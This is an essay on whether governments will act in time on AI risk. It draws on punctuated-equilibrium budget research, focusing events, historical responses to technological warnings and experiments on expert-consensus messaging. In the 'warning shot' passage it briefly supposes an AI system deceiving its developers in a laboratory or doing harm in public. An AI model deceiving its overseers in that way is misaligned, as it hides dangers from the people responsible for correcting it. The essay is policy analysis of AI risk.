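Other results fit his theory less well. Peters and Hogwood concluded that wars and energy crises don't follow the same cycle, because the event itself holds the public's attention, as the Second World War did. Governments also kept replacing what they had set up, partly to correct mistakes they had made in a hurry. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. So a drop in public excitement doesn't mean that officials have stopped work.

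Peters and Hogwood also compared government activity with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem, which gives a rough idea of whether elites move before voters do. In eleven of the twelve policy areas, activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one. Government activity peaked first only in social welfare. This gives little support to the view that elites will act on AI risk unprompted. But decades are a crude unit, and elites could have acted years before voters within the same decade. Counting organisations is also a crude measure of activity, because a government can rearrange its departments without changing policy, and vice versa.

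### Long neglect, then a jump

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner offered a more general explanation of why governments seem to ignore a problem for years and then suddenly do a great deal about it. They called the pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability interrupted by rapid change.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, give the example of Social Security, the American state pension. Between 1939 and 1950, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged Congress to expand the programme. Committees held hearings, and legislators introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have raised money that the government badly needed during the war, since contributions would have come in long before most of the pensions were due. But Congress made only two very minor adjustments until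 1950, when it raised benefits by 77% and extended them to many more people. Real spending on the programme grew by 3% in the year before the reform, 25% in the year after it and 37% in the following year.

Jones and colleagues attribute this to friction. People in government must notice that there is a decision to make, gather information, reach agreement and then carry out what they agreed. Each step takes effort, and more is needed as a proposal advances. Getting a hearing is easier than getting a vote, and getting a bill through one house of Congress is easier than getting it through both. Small pressures therefore achieve little, but when the pressure is great enough to overcome the resistance, the change tends to be large. Jones and colleagues compare this to earthquakes, in which friction holds the plates of the earth's crust in place while strain builds, until they slip.

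If they are right, governments should make very many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and surprisingly few of moderate size. To check this, they used the money Congress authorised in each budget category from 1947 to 2000. For each category and year they calculated

change = (this year's amount − last year's amount) / last year's amount,

after adjusting for inflation. They then put all the changes into one chart. It has a tall, narrow peak, because most budgets barely moved, and long tails on both sides, with more very large increases than very large cuts. The extreme changes accounted for most of the total change.

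They measured this shape with a statistic called kurtosis. If *x* is a change and *μ* is the average change, then

kurtosis = average of (*x* − *μ*)⁴ / [average of (*x* − *μ*)²]².

Raising deviations to the fourth power gives extreme values far more weight than ordinary ones. Suppose that 98 of 100 budgets stay the same, one rises by 50% and one falls by 50%. The average squared deviation is 50 and the average fourth power is 125,000, so the kurtosis is 125,000 / 50², or 50. If half the budgets rose by 7% and the other half fell by 7%, the average squared deviation would be almost the same, at 49, but the kurtosis would be 1. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

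Jones and colleagues examined 15 datasets with 305,486 observations, including congressional hearings, newspaper coverage, laws, budgets, elections and stock market returns. All 15 datasets had more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. Kurtosis, a measure of how prominent those extremes are, was higher in institutions where decisions are harder to make, as the friction theory predicts. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) later found the same pattern of narrow peaks and long tails in budgets from several countries.

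Fat tails seem well established. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) calls the finding "highly robust". Researchers agree less on the exact shape of the distribution and how to measure it. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a 2020 paper, co-written by Jones, that warns against using a common type of graph to conclude that budgets follow a particular mathematical law. Kurtosis can also be unreliable in small samples, so many researchers prefer a variant called L-kurtosis. Workman and Thomas (2024) note a debate over whether even L-kurtosis captures the features the theory is about.

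A bigger difficulty is that none of these figures measure the problems themselves. Budgets could jump because governments ignored a steadily growing danger, or because the danger itself grew suddenly, as in a war. Comparing institutions helps, since friction would explain why institutions that make it harder to act are more erratic. But the comparison doesn't show whether a particular jump was an overreaction or made up for ten years of delay. A sudden burst of AI regulation could easily be either.

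### Why some disasters change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which are sudden harms that can set off such a jump. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and concentrates that harm in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials to play down.

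Birkland argued that a disaster's effect on policy depends heavily on who is ready to use it. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers wanted safer buildings and could present each new earthquake as a reason for them. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates at the time, so Congress tended to debate relief for the victims more than prevention of the next disaster. After a nuclear accident, the industry and its opponents could each offer an account of it, and the argument might continue without much new policy.

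People who work on AI risk often hope for a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that shows the danger is real. Such an incident might make a poor focusing event. If an AI system deceives its developers in a laboratory, the company will know first and may have the only records. If a system does harm in public, its maker may blame a careless customer, while others blame the system's own goals. A government would have to decide which explanation to accept before choosing a remedy. People who had already worked out how to investigate such an incident would be valuable then.

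### What gets a legislator to look at AI?

An experiment has directly tested what attracts politicians' attention to AI, though attracting attention is a much smaller step than passing a law. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly assigning six versions of the email (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

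Some legislators received a story about either competition between the United States and China or the police's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Some emails emphasised economic and geopolitical competition, and others emphasised ethical and social effects. Every email included an invitation to a webinar. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

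Schiff and Schiff (2023) found in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information, and found no difference between the economic and ethical emphases. Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and resources, and also in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

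These are relative increases, so the absolute effect depends on how many offices in the control group responded. A 34% increase would raise a response rate of 10 in every 100 offices to about 13, but a rate of 1 in every 100 to fewer than 2. The control email also offered less to click on, so part of the effect may come from a fact sheet or story about AI being more appealing than a link to an organisation's home page. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT made AI widely discussed, and its messages were about competition and ethics, so it may not predict how legislators would react to a warning about human extinction.

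The result does suggest that people who warn about AI needn't choose between evidence and a vivid example. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of federal AI policy in the United States, found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful in drawing attention to their concerns but only partly successful in changing policy, because the government added those concerns to a traditional strategy built around innovation. Party politics may also limit what attention achieves. *How new issues become polarized* (2025), which surveyed 129 state legislators, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan but that later developments have put this in doubt.

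### From visible signs to action

The hopeful argument relies on AI improving smoothly enough for elites to see what is coming. But governments may handle smooth improvement badly, because no single year's advance is large enough to overcome the friction. If Jones and Baumgartner are right, governments will most likely respond to a steady series of warnings by doing very little for a long time, then a great deal at once. That could be enough if AI's early failures are survivable and governments act before the dangerous systems arrive. A government that reacted to AI as slowly as Congress reacted to Social Security would take eleven years.

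The need for ready proposals is a more serious problem for the idea that elites will cope without special efforts, because somebody has to prepare those proposals while the subject is still unpopular. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy window for AI safety has a 20% chance of opening each year, and that a government acts whenever a workable plan is ready when the window opens. If a plan is always ready, the chance of action within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a plan is ready only half the time, the yearly chance falls to 10% and the five-year chance to about 41%.

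The people who write a plan needn't be the ones who worried first. Civil servants, academics and company engineers plan for all sorts of dangers as part of their ordinary jobs, and some of that work may suit AI. But they need a reason to start before a policy window opens. Even after a government adopts a policy, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out, significant obstacles often remain. For example, a law requiring safety tests on AI would do little good if the agency responsible had nobody who could run them.

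## Did governments act on earlier warnings about technology?

Governments have sometimes acted on a technological danger before it hurt anyone, but they have also done too little for decades about some dangers that scientists agreed on. Their response seems to have depended more on the cost of acting and who had to pay it than on the quality of the warning.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they don't burn and are barely toxic. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. According to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, the warning drew little reaction until the two chemists called for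 a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Consumers then boycotted CFC sprays, and the United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased them out. Sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, but growth in other uses offset the reduction.

The science was still uncertain. Some researchers doubted the warning, and even the projections behind it showed no noticeable loss of ozone until the middle of the twenty-first century. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman and two British colleagues reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, which nobody had expected. In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, thirteen years after the first warning.

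The protocol was not an adequate response at first. It required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and these gases last so long that they would have gone on building up. If a gas has an average lifetime of *τ* years, the share still in the air after *t* years is

share left = e^(−*t*/*τ*).

CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, so about 61% of what leaked out in 1980 will still be in the air in 2030. Governments tightened the treaty several times, and it has now ended almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. According to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, the concentration of these substances in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s, and the ozone layer will probably recover by about mid-century.

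President Reagan's administration generally disliked costly environmental rules, yet it led the push for the Montreal Protocol. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) attributes this largely to self-interest. The government's own analysis found that the benefits to Americans, mostly from fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the cost. Sunstein adds that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had acted alone.

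A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) disputes that cost-benefit analysis explains the treaty. Cost-benefit analysis can't explain the early bans on sprays, at least, because Willi and colleagues know of no credible estimate of costs and benefits from the 1970s. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) emphasises substitutes, which made action so cheap that rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to build their own CFC industries.

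Many of the substitutes, however, came into use only once companies expected to need them. After a year of research in anticipation of the treaty, AT&T and Bell Laboratories had a partly plant-based cleaning fluid that could replace half the use of one CFC. Willi and colleagues argue that many replacements were already feasible in the mid-1970s, and that if they had been used then, the ozone hole would have been smaller and recovered earlier. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, attributed the world's escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

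### Recombinant DNA

The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA were doing the research themselves. By the early 1970s they could splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He shelved the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest kinds of experiment. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

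In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to restart most of the recombinant DNA research that scientists had paused in 1974, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded. The process took two years and was not prompted by an injury.

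This speed was possible partly because the pause delayed only a small number of researchers, most of whom depended on public grants, and companies had hardly begun to sell anything made this way. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Congress considered bills that would have covered them but passed none.

The lack of an accident doesn't prove that the precautions worked. NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than scientists had feared. The biologists at Asilomar also set the agenda themselves. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison complain in The Conversation (2023) that the public had almost no say, and think a wider group would probably have asked who could afford the resulting treatments.

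### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, to save memory. In January 2000, a program calculating the age of a four-year-old born in 1995 would subtract 95 from 00 and get minus 95. Programs that ran pensions, payrolls or power stations could make similar mistakes.

A few programmers had warned of the Year 2000 computer bug by the 1970s, but most large organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, President Clinton set up a council to oversee American preparations. Experts agreed that the fault existed but disagreed about how much it would break. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost of American repairs at about $100 billion.

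The Y2K bug caused few failures. One of the more serious was at a hospital in Sheffield, England, where a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs made beforehand prevented a disaster. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea spent far less and also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that such countries relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from products that companies elsewhere had already fixed.

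Both sides are probably partly right. Some repairs were essential, but many organisations could have waited and fixed minor faults as they appeared. Organisations also had good reasons to act, since nobody could dispute the deadline and repairs protected each organisation's own systems whether or not others did the same.

### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study the danger from asteroids, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. Astronomers reached 90% around 2010, and for most of that time the search cost only a few million dollars a year.

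In 2005 Congress set a more demanding goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. By the deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half. But in 2022 NASA showed that it could change a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

Governments therefore dealt fairly well with the asteroids that could end civilisation, and less well with those that could destroy a city or a small country. Few policies have been easier to adopt, because no industry stood to lose money, scientists could calculate the odds, and one country could do most of the work alone. Even so, 18 years passed between Alvarez's paper and NASA's first goal.

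### Climate change

In June 1988 a NASA scientist told the US Senate that the planet was warming and that human activity was almost certainly responsible. Later that year governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the evidence, and the panel published its first report in 1990. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) describes a strong scientific consensus by 2001.

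Governments agreed a framework treaty on climate change in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for rich countries, in 1997. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement that did not also bind developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement in 2015, but each chose its own target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Policy has still had some effect, since subsidies helped make solar power cheap and forecasts of warming by 2100 have come down.

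Organised campaigns to spread doubt about the science made action harder, but cutting emissions would have been difficult without them. Suppose that a country's own cuts bring the world a benefit *B*, of which the country receives a share *s*, and that the cuts cost it *c*. It gains by acting alone if

*s* × *B* > *c*.

If *B* is 50 and *s* is 10%, the country's own benefit is 5. If the cuts cost 1, as with a chemical that has cheap substitutes, the country should act whatever others do. If they cost 10, as with a fuel that runs the whole economy, the country loses 5 by acting alone. But if ten such countries acted, each would receive 50 for a cost of 10. They need an agreement, though each would do best by breaking it while the others kept it. Legal Planet adds that the people warming will hurt most are relatively poor, so they can't pay the big emitters to stop.

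Jonah Sinick, who did the research for MIRI, thought climate policy reveals little about AI, partly because warming threatens policy-makers personally much less than AI does. He found the 2008 financial crisis more worrying. A recession hurts most businesses and many powerful people, yet senior officials had ignored Brooksley Born, a regulator who warned about excessive borrowing. No agency was responsible for some of the risks. Sinick called this a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI risk. He relied mainly on one book, but the crisis suggests that having something to lose isn't enough to make leaders act.

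### Pandemics

Governments have both overreacted and underreacted to the threat of pandemics. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes the US response after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu in January 1976. One of them died, and the virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but his committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some died as a result of the programme, and the epidemic never came.

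By 2020, experts had warned for years that a new coronavirus might spread around the world. SARS, a related disease, had killed nearly 800 people in 2003. Many governments had written plans and held exercises, but most had not stored enough equipment. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) compares their response to COVID-19 with how they might respond to AI. She notes that Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

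She concluded from COVID-19 that gradual progress in AI, or "slow takeoff", may not be much safer than a sudden jump unless institutions improve. Gradual progress should let institutions learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is real. Institutions had the same opportunities during COVID-19, and she thought most wasted them. For example, lessons from SARS did not carry over well because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. Anyone who acted before others agreed also risked seeming to overreact.

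Some of her readers thought the comparison too pessimistic. Most institutions took about two months to act, which was slow for a virus but would be fast for AI if there were several years of warning. Developers might also fix faults while AI systems are still weak, as Shah expected, whereas nobody can stop every new virus from appearing. Others replied that most of the failures over COVID-19 were failures to deal with simple problems that experts had already described.

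The readers' point about time seems right, but extra years help only if governments use them. Acting on the warnings before 2020 would have cost little, and most governments still did too little. Institutions can evidently learn from a disaster if they survive it. In a later review of her post, Krakovna found some encouragement in the faster response to Omicron, a variant that appeared in late 2021. South Korea changed its rules for approving tests after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, and it was testing widely within weeks in 2020.

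### How many warnings are false?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined 14 hazards and found early warnings that governments had failed to act on. For instance, doctors reported injuries from radiation in 1896, and a clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. The agency suggested that governments delay partly because the costs of prevention are usually definite and immediate, and it is clear who will bear them, while the costs of doing nothing are vague and come later. Governments might also reasonably hesitate if most warnings turn out to be wrong.

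The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For a second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger did not exist.

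Critics listed 88 cases as overreactions, including ozone depletion and global warming. Only 4 were overreactions, among them the swine flu programme. Another 28 were real risks and 32 were unresolved. In 11 cases no government had regulated anything, and the remaining 13 involved some other harm or a trade-off between risks.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the method labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and doubtful statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

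The result depends even more on the unresolved cases. Hansen and Tickner judged 32 cases to be either real risks or false alarms, and 4 of them, or 12.5%, were false alarms. If half of the 32 unresolved cases proved harmless, the share would rise to 20 out of 64, or about 31%. If all of them did, it would be 36 out of 64, or about 56%. So the study doesn't establish that false alarms are rare. But its cases came largely from writers looking for overreactions, and many of those writers' examples were real dangers.

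### Famous cases are not a random sample

Lists of past warnings can mislead because the warnings on them aren't chosen at random. Disasters attract books and inquiries, while a danger that officials dealt with early may leave only a few memos. Suppose governments act in time on 60 of 100 real dangers, and the other 40 become disasters. If historians remember 90% of the disasters but only 20% of the successes, they will remember 36 disasters and 12 successes, and conclude that governments succeed 25% of the time instead of 60%. Someone who wants to show that treaties work can overstate the success rate by citing only the ozone layer.

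The dispute over the year 2000 computer repairs is hard to settle because an averted disaster looks like a false alarm afterwards.

*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) reduced such bias by using a random sample of risks. Commentators had used prominent examples to argue that Europe was more cautious than America, or the reverse. The study instead drew 100 risks from 2,878 compiled from published lists. On average, it found no significant difference in how cautiously the two regulated from 1970 to 2004. A similar sample of warnings would show better than the six cases here whether governments act in time, though it would still leave out dangers that nobody had listed.

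### What went with success, and does AI share it?

| Danger | Early warning | Visible harm before main action | Expert agreement | Cost and who paid | Time to main action | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | Antarctic hole | Partial, then strong | Modest; CFC makers and users | 13 years | Yes, after revisions |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | None | On caution, not on the danger | Small; researchers | 2 years | Probably, but the danger was small |
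| Year 2000 problem | 1970s | Very little | On the fault, not its effects | High; computer owners | About 20 years | Yes, perhaps more than enough |
| Asteroids | 1980 | Comet hitting Jupiter | Strong | Very small; taxpayers | 18 years | For the largest |
| Climate change | 1988 | Gradual warming | Strong by 2001 | Very high; most of the economy | 9 years to Kyoto, 27 to Paris | No |
| COVID-19 | Years before 2020 | Earlier epidemics | Strong on the danger, not its timing | Moderate for preparation; taxpayers | Weeks or months after the outbreak | No, in most countries |

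Six cases are too few to separate one cause from another, but they count against some simple explanations. Strong expert agreement did not lead to success on climate change, and biologists acted on recombinant DNA without knowing how dangerous it was. Visible harm wasn't necessary for action either. The four successes are more alike in who paid and who benefited. The people who had to fix the year 2000 problem spent a great deal, but they were protecting themselves. The other three problems cost little to address, and in each case a small group or a single country could do much of the work without waiting for the rest of the world.

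AI is like climate change in some of these respects. Restraint could cost companies and countries a great deal of money, and rivals who kept going would benefit. There is also no known substitute that does everything a dangerous system would do without the danger. Chemists looking for a replacement for CFCs knew that it had to cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone, and they could test whether it did. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a very capable AI system is safe.

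In other respects AI is more like ozone depletion. A few companies build the most capable systems, as a few once made most CFCs, so governments would have fewer businesses to regulate than they do with fossil fuels. A country well ahead of the others could also reduce the danger a great deal by slowing down, and its leaders would share fully in the benefit. The case for acting alone is weaker if several countries are level, because one country's restraint would then achieve much less.

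The most successful responses were inadequate at first. Governments revised the ozone treaty as evidence came in, and NASA could extend its asteroid search after finding the largest ones. Correcting the response later would work for AI only if the early mistakes were survivable.

The successes also don't show that elites act without special efforts. Molina and Rowland campaigned for a ban, Berg and his colleagues halted their own experiments, and astronomers spent years making the case for a search. However, few people seem to have made such efforts far in advance. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked at 20 possible examples of people tackling a severe problem decades ahead, without wider scientific concern or experience of similar problems. It found no clear case, though six might qualify on closer study. It may have missed cases, since the search took only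 10 to 20 hours and early efforts that succeeded quietly would be among the hardest to find.

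## Does agreement among experts change minds?

Strong agreement among climate scientists did not lead governments to cut emissions enough, but it may have made voters and politicians more worried than they would have been without it. Agreement among AI experts might do the same. Most research on this question is about climate change. Researchers tell people how many scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, then ask them what they believe and what they want done about it.

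### The gateway belief model

Expert consensus is broad agreement among specialists on a factual question, and perceived consensus is what other people think the specialists agree on. About 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming, but Americans in one large experiment, on average, guessed that only 67% had.

According to the gateway belief model, closing this gap changes other beliefs too. A woman who hears the 97% figure first raises her estimate of how many scientists agree. She treats expert agreement as a sign that the experts are right, so she becomes more confident that the planet is warming and that humans are responsible, and she worries more. These changes then make her more willing to support action. Perceived consensus is called the "gateway" because the message affects her other beliefs, her worry and her support for action through it.

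*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the model in a survey of 1,104 Americans. They answered questions at the start and end, and all but a control group saw a message about the consensus in between. The message raised people's estimate of the consensus by 12.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The effect shrinks quickly after that. Each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points more belief that the climate is changing and 0.15 points more belief that humans are the cause. The message therefore accounts for

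12.8 × 0.12 = 1.5 points and 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points.

The same calculation for worry, which has several routes through the model, gives about 1.3 points. Each point on these three measures went with 0.08, 0.08 and 0.19 points more support for action, so the total effect on support is

(1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.3 × 0.19) = 0.5 points.

A rise of 13 points in perceived consensus has become half a point of support.

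Two larger experiments show the same pattern. In *The Gateway Belief Model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) recruited 6,301 Americans and disguised the study's purpose with questions about the Apple Watch and Star Wars. Half read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused global warming was happening, and the other half did a word-sorting task. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested a similar message on 10,527 people.

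Both papers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.88 means the average person who saw the message moved further than about 81% of the control group. For a *d* of 0.09, the figure is about 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

| Outcome | van der Linden and colleagues, 2019 | Većkalov and colleagues, 2024 |
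|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Telling people that scientists agree changes what they think scientists believe much more than it changes what they believe themselves. Its effect on support for action is tiny or absent. In the American experiment, support rose by 0.08 of a point more with the message than without it, on a seven-point scale. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support, though their margin of error includes a very small one.

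Većkalov and colleagues recruited participants largely through social media, and about two-thirds had a university degree. These participants had less room to change their minds, since they already put the consensus at 85% on average. The researchers also tested a second message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it worked no better than the first.

The large first effect does not seem to come only from people repeating the number they have just read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* treats every answer at or near 97% as mere repetition and still finds that the message corrects people's estimates. Participants who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than the others did, which is hard to explain if they were only remembering a figure.

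### Who counts as an expert?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has been the model's most persistent critic. He argues that people judge whether someone is an expert partly by whether that person's conclusions suit their own group. In a 2011 study, he and two colleagues showed Americans the credentials of a fictional scientist and an extract from his book. People who favoured hierarchy and free enterprise were much more likely to consider him an expert if he played down the danger of climate change, while people with more egalitarian values were much more likely to if he stressed it. If Kahan is right, people who dislike what 97% of experts say may decide that those experts are not real experts.

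He also objected to how the 2015 paper presented its results, and in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* he set out to report experimental results that he said it had left out. The 2015 paper's published averages show that worry rose by 4.5 points and support for action by 1.7, but they combine people who saw the message with people who did not. This matters because worry can rise even among people who do not see the message. In the 2019 experiment, it rose by 0.28 of a point among people who saw the message and by 0.18 among those who had only sorted words.

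The replication answered that complaint by reporting the two groups separately. A harder problem is that researchers can randomly assign who sees a message but not whose worry then increases. The later steps of the model therefore rest on correlations between changes, some of which could have another cause, such as a general willingness to go along with the survey.

The experiments mostly favour the model's defenders on group identity. American conservatives raised their estimate of the consensus more than liberals did, and in the 27-country study, people who distrusted climate scientists raised theirs more than people who trusted them. Neither study found the backlash that Kahan's theory predicts. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people can revise their view of what scientists think without giving up anything important to their identity.

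But conservatives also had further to move, because their average starting estimate was 62%, compared with 76% for liberals. Većkalov and colleagues say that a left-leaning person is likely to move more than a right-leaning person who starts from the same estimate. That fits Kahan's view that people are less receptive to conclusions their side dislikes, though the effect is much weaker than outright rejection of the experts.

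The two sides also tested different things. Kahan's participants judged one scientist who had taken a position, while the consensus messages gave a percentage without presenting any individual scientist. Outside a laboratory, people usually hear about experts from a commentator or politician they already like or dislike, and Kahan doubts that the laboratory results carry over to those conditions. He and others point out that years of publicity had hardly changed public understanding of the consensus. Defenders of consensus messaging reply that too few people heard the message and that opponents were spreading misinformation at the same time.

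### When experts disagree in public

Political strategists have long assumed that visible disagreement among experts weakens support for action. In 2002 the strategist Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate" about global warming.

Some evidence suggests he was right. A 2014 study by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a little perceived dissent among scientists can reduce support for environmental policy. Other experiments have found that consensus messages persuade less when someone contests them. In PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, van der Linden says that misinformation about the consensus has less predictable effects on particular beliefs but still undermines support for action. He adds that this research did not use representative samples.

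Disagreement may also reduce trust in the experts themselves. *Learning from and about scientists* reports an experiment with 2,545 people in which hearing about the consensus made climate scientists seem more credible, especially more skilled. This gain in credibility accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change. Open disagreement could therefore make scientists seem less competent, but that is an inference from evidence about agreement.

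Americans trust AI scientists less than they trust climate scientists, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, mainly because many people think AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences. So people who distrust AI scientists may already be worried about AI. The underlying paper's title, as given in *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025), also describes views of AI science as "less politicized", which might make it easier for AI experts to reach both parties.

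People are often right to become less certain when experts disagree. AI experts differ widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and a voter who hears only from the most worried ones gets a misleading picture of expert opinion. Reports of disagreement do harm when they make a small dissenting minority look like half the field.

### Do people follow politicians instead?

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or party about what supporters should think about an issue. In a 2012 study, Robert Brulle and two other sociologists combined 74 surveys to track Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010, and compared the effects of elite cues and scientific information. The economy and what politicians in Congress said and did affected concern most. News coverage also mattered, but it largely followed the politicians and the economy. Publicising the science had a minimal effect,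 and extreme weather had none.

Cues from political opponents can also push people away from a view. In *Party Cues in the News*, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied doubt about climate change since the 1980s, using nearly 200 polls and an automated analysis of news coverage. They found that Republicans grew more sceptical partly in reaction to Democratic politicians who urged action. An experiment with 3,000 Americans also supported this explanation.

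A more recent experiment, not about AI or climate, found both kinds of reaction to President Trump's endorsements. According to Particle News' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill he endorsed, while his opponents would give up roughly $33 a month in savings to oppose one.

These results don't prove that politicians persuade better than scientists. Brulle and colleagues followed a whole country for nine years, while the consensus experiments measured the effect of reading one sentence. Politicians also respond to voters, so public opinion may have shaped some of what politicians said. But the research on cues suggests that the effect of an expert warning may depend heavily on which politicians repeat it. If only one party takes up AI risk, its support could turn the other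 party's voters against the idea.

Americans have begun to divide by party on AI, but more over AI companies than over regulation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but that Republicans have since become more favourable and Democrats much less so. Yet when a polling firm asked 2,014 Americans in January 2026 whether AI should be regulated, 78% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats said yes, according to CTech, a business news site. Trump had by then threatened to withhold federal money from states with AI rules he considered burdensome, but his supporters had evidently not turned against regulation.

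### Telling people what AI experts believe

No published experiment appears to have told people how many AI experts expect a catastrophe and then measured their support for policy. The closest is an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024). It asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered, showed them one of eleven arguments and asked again. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

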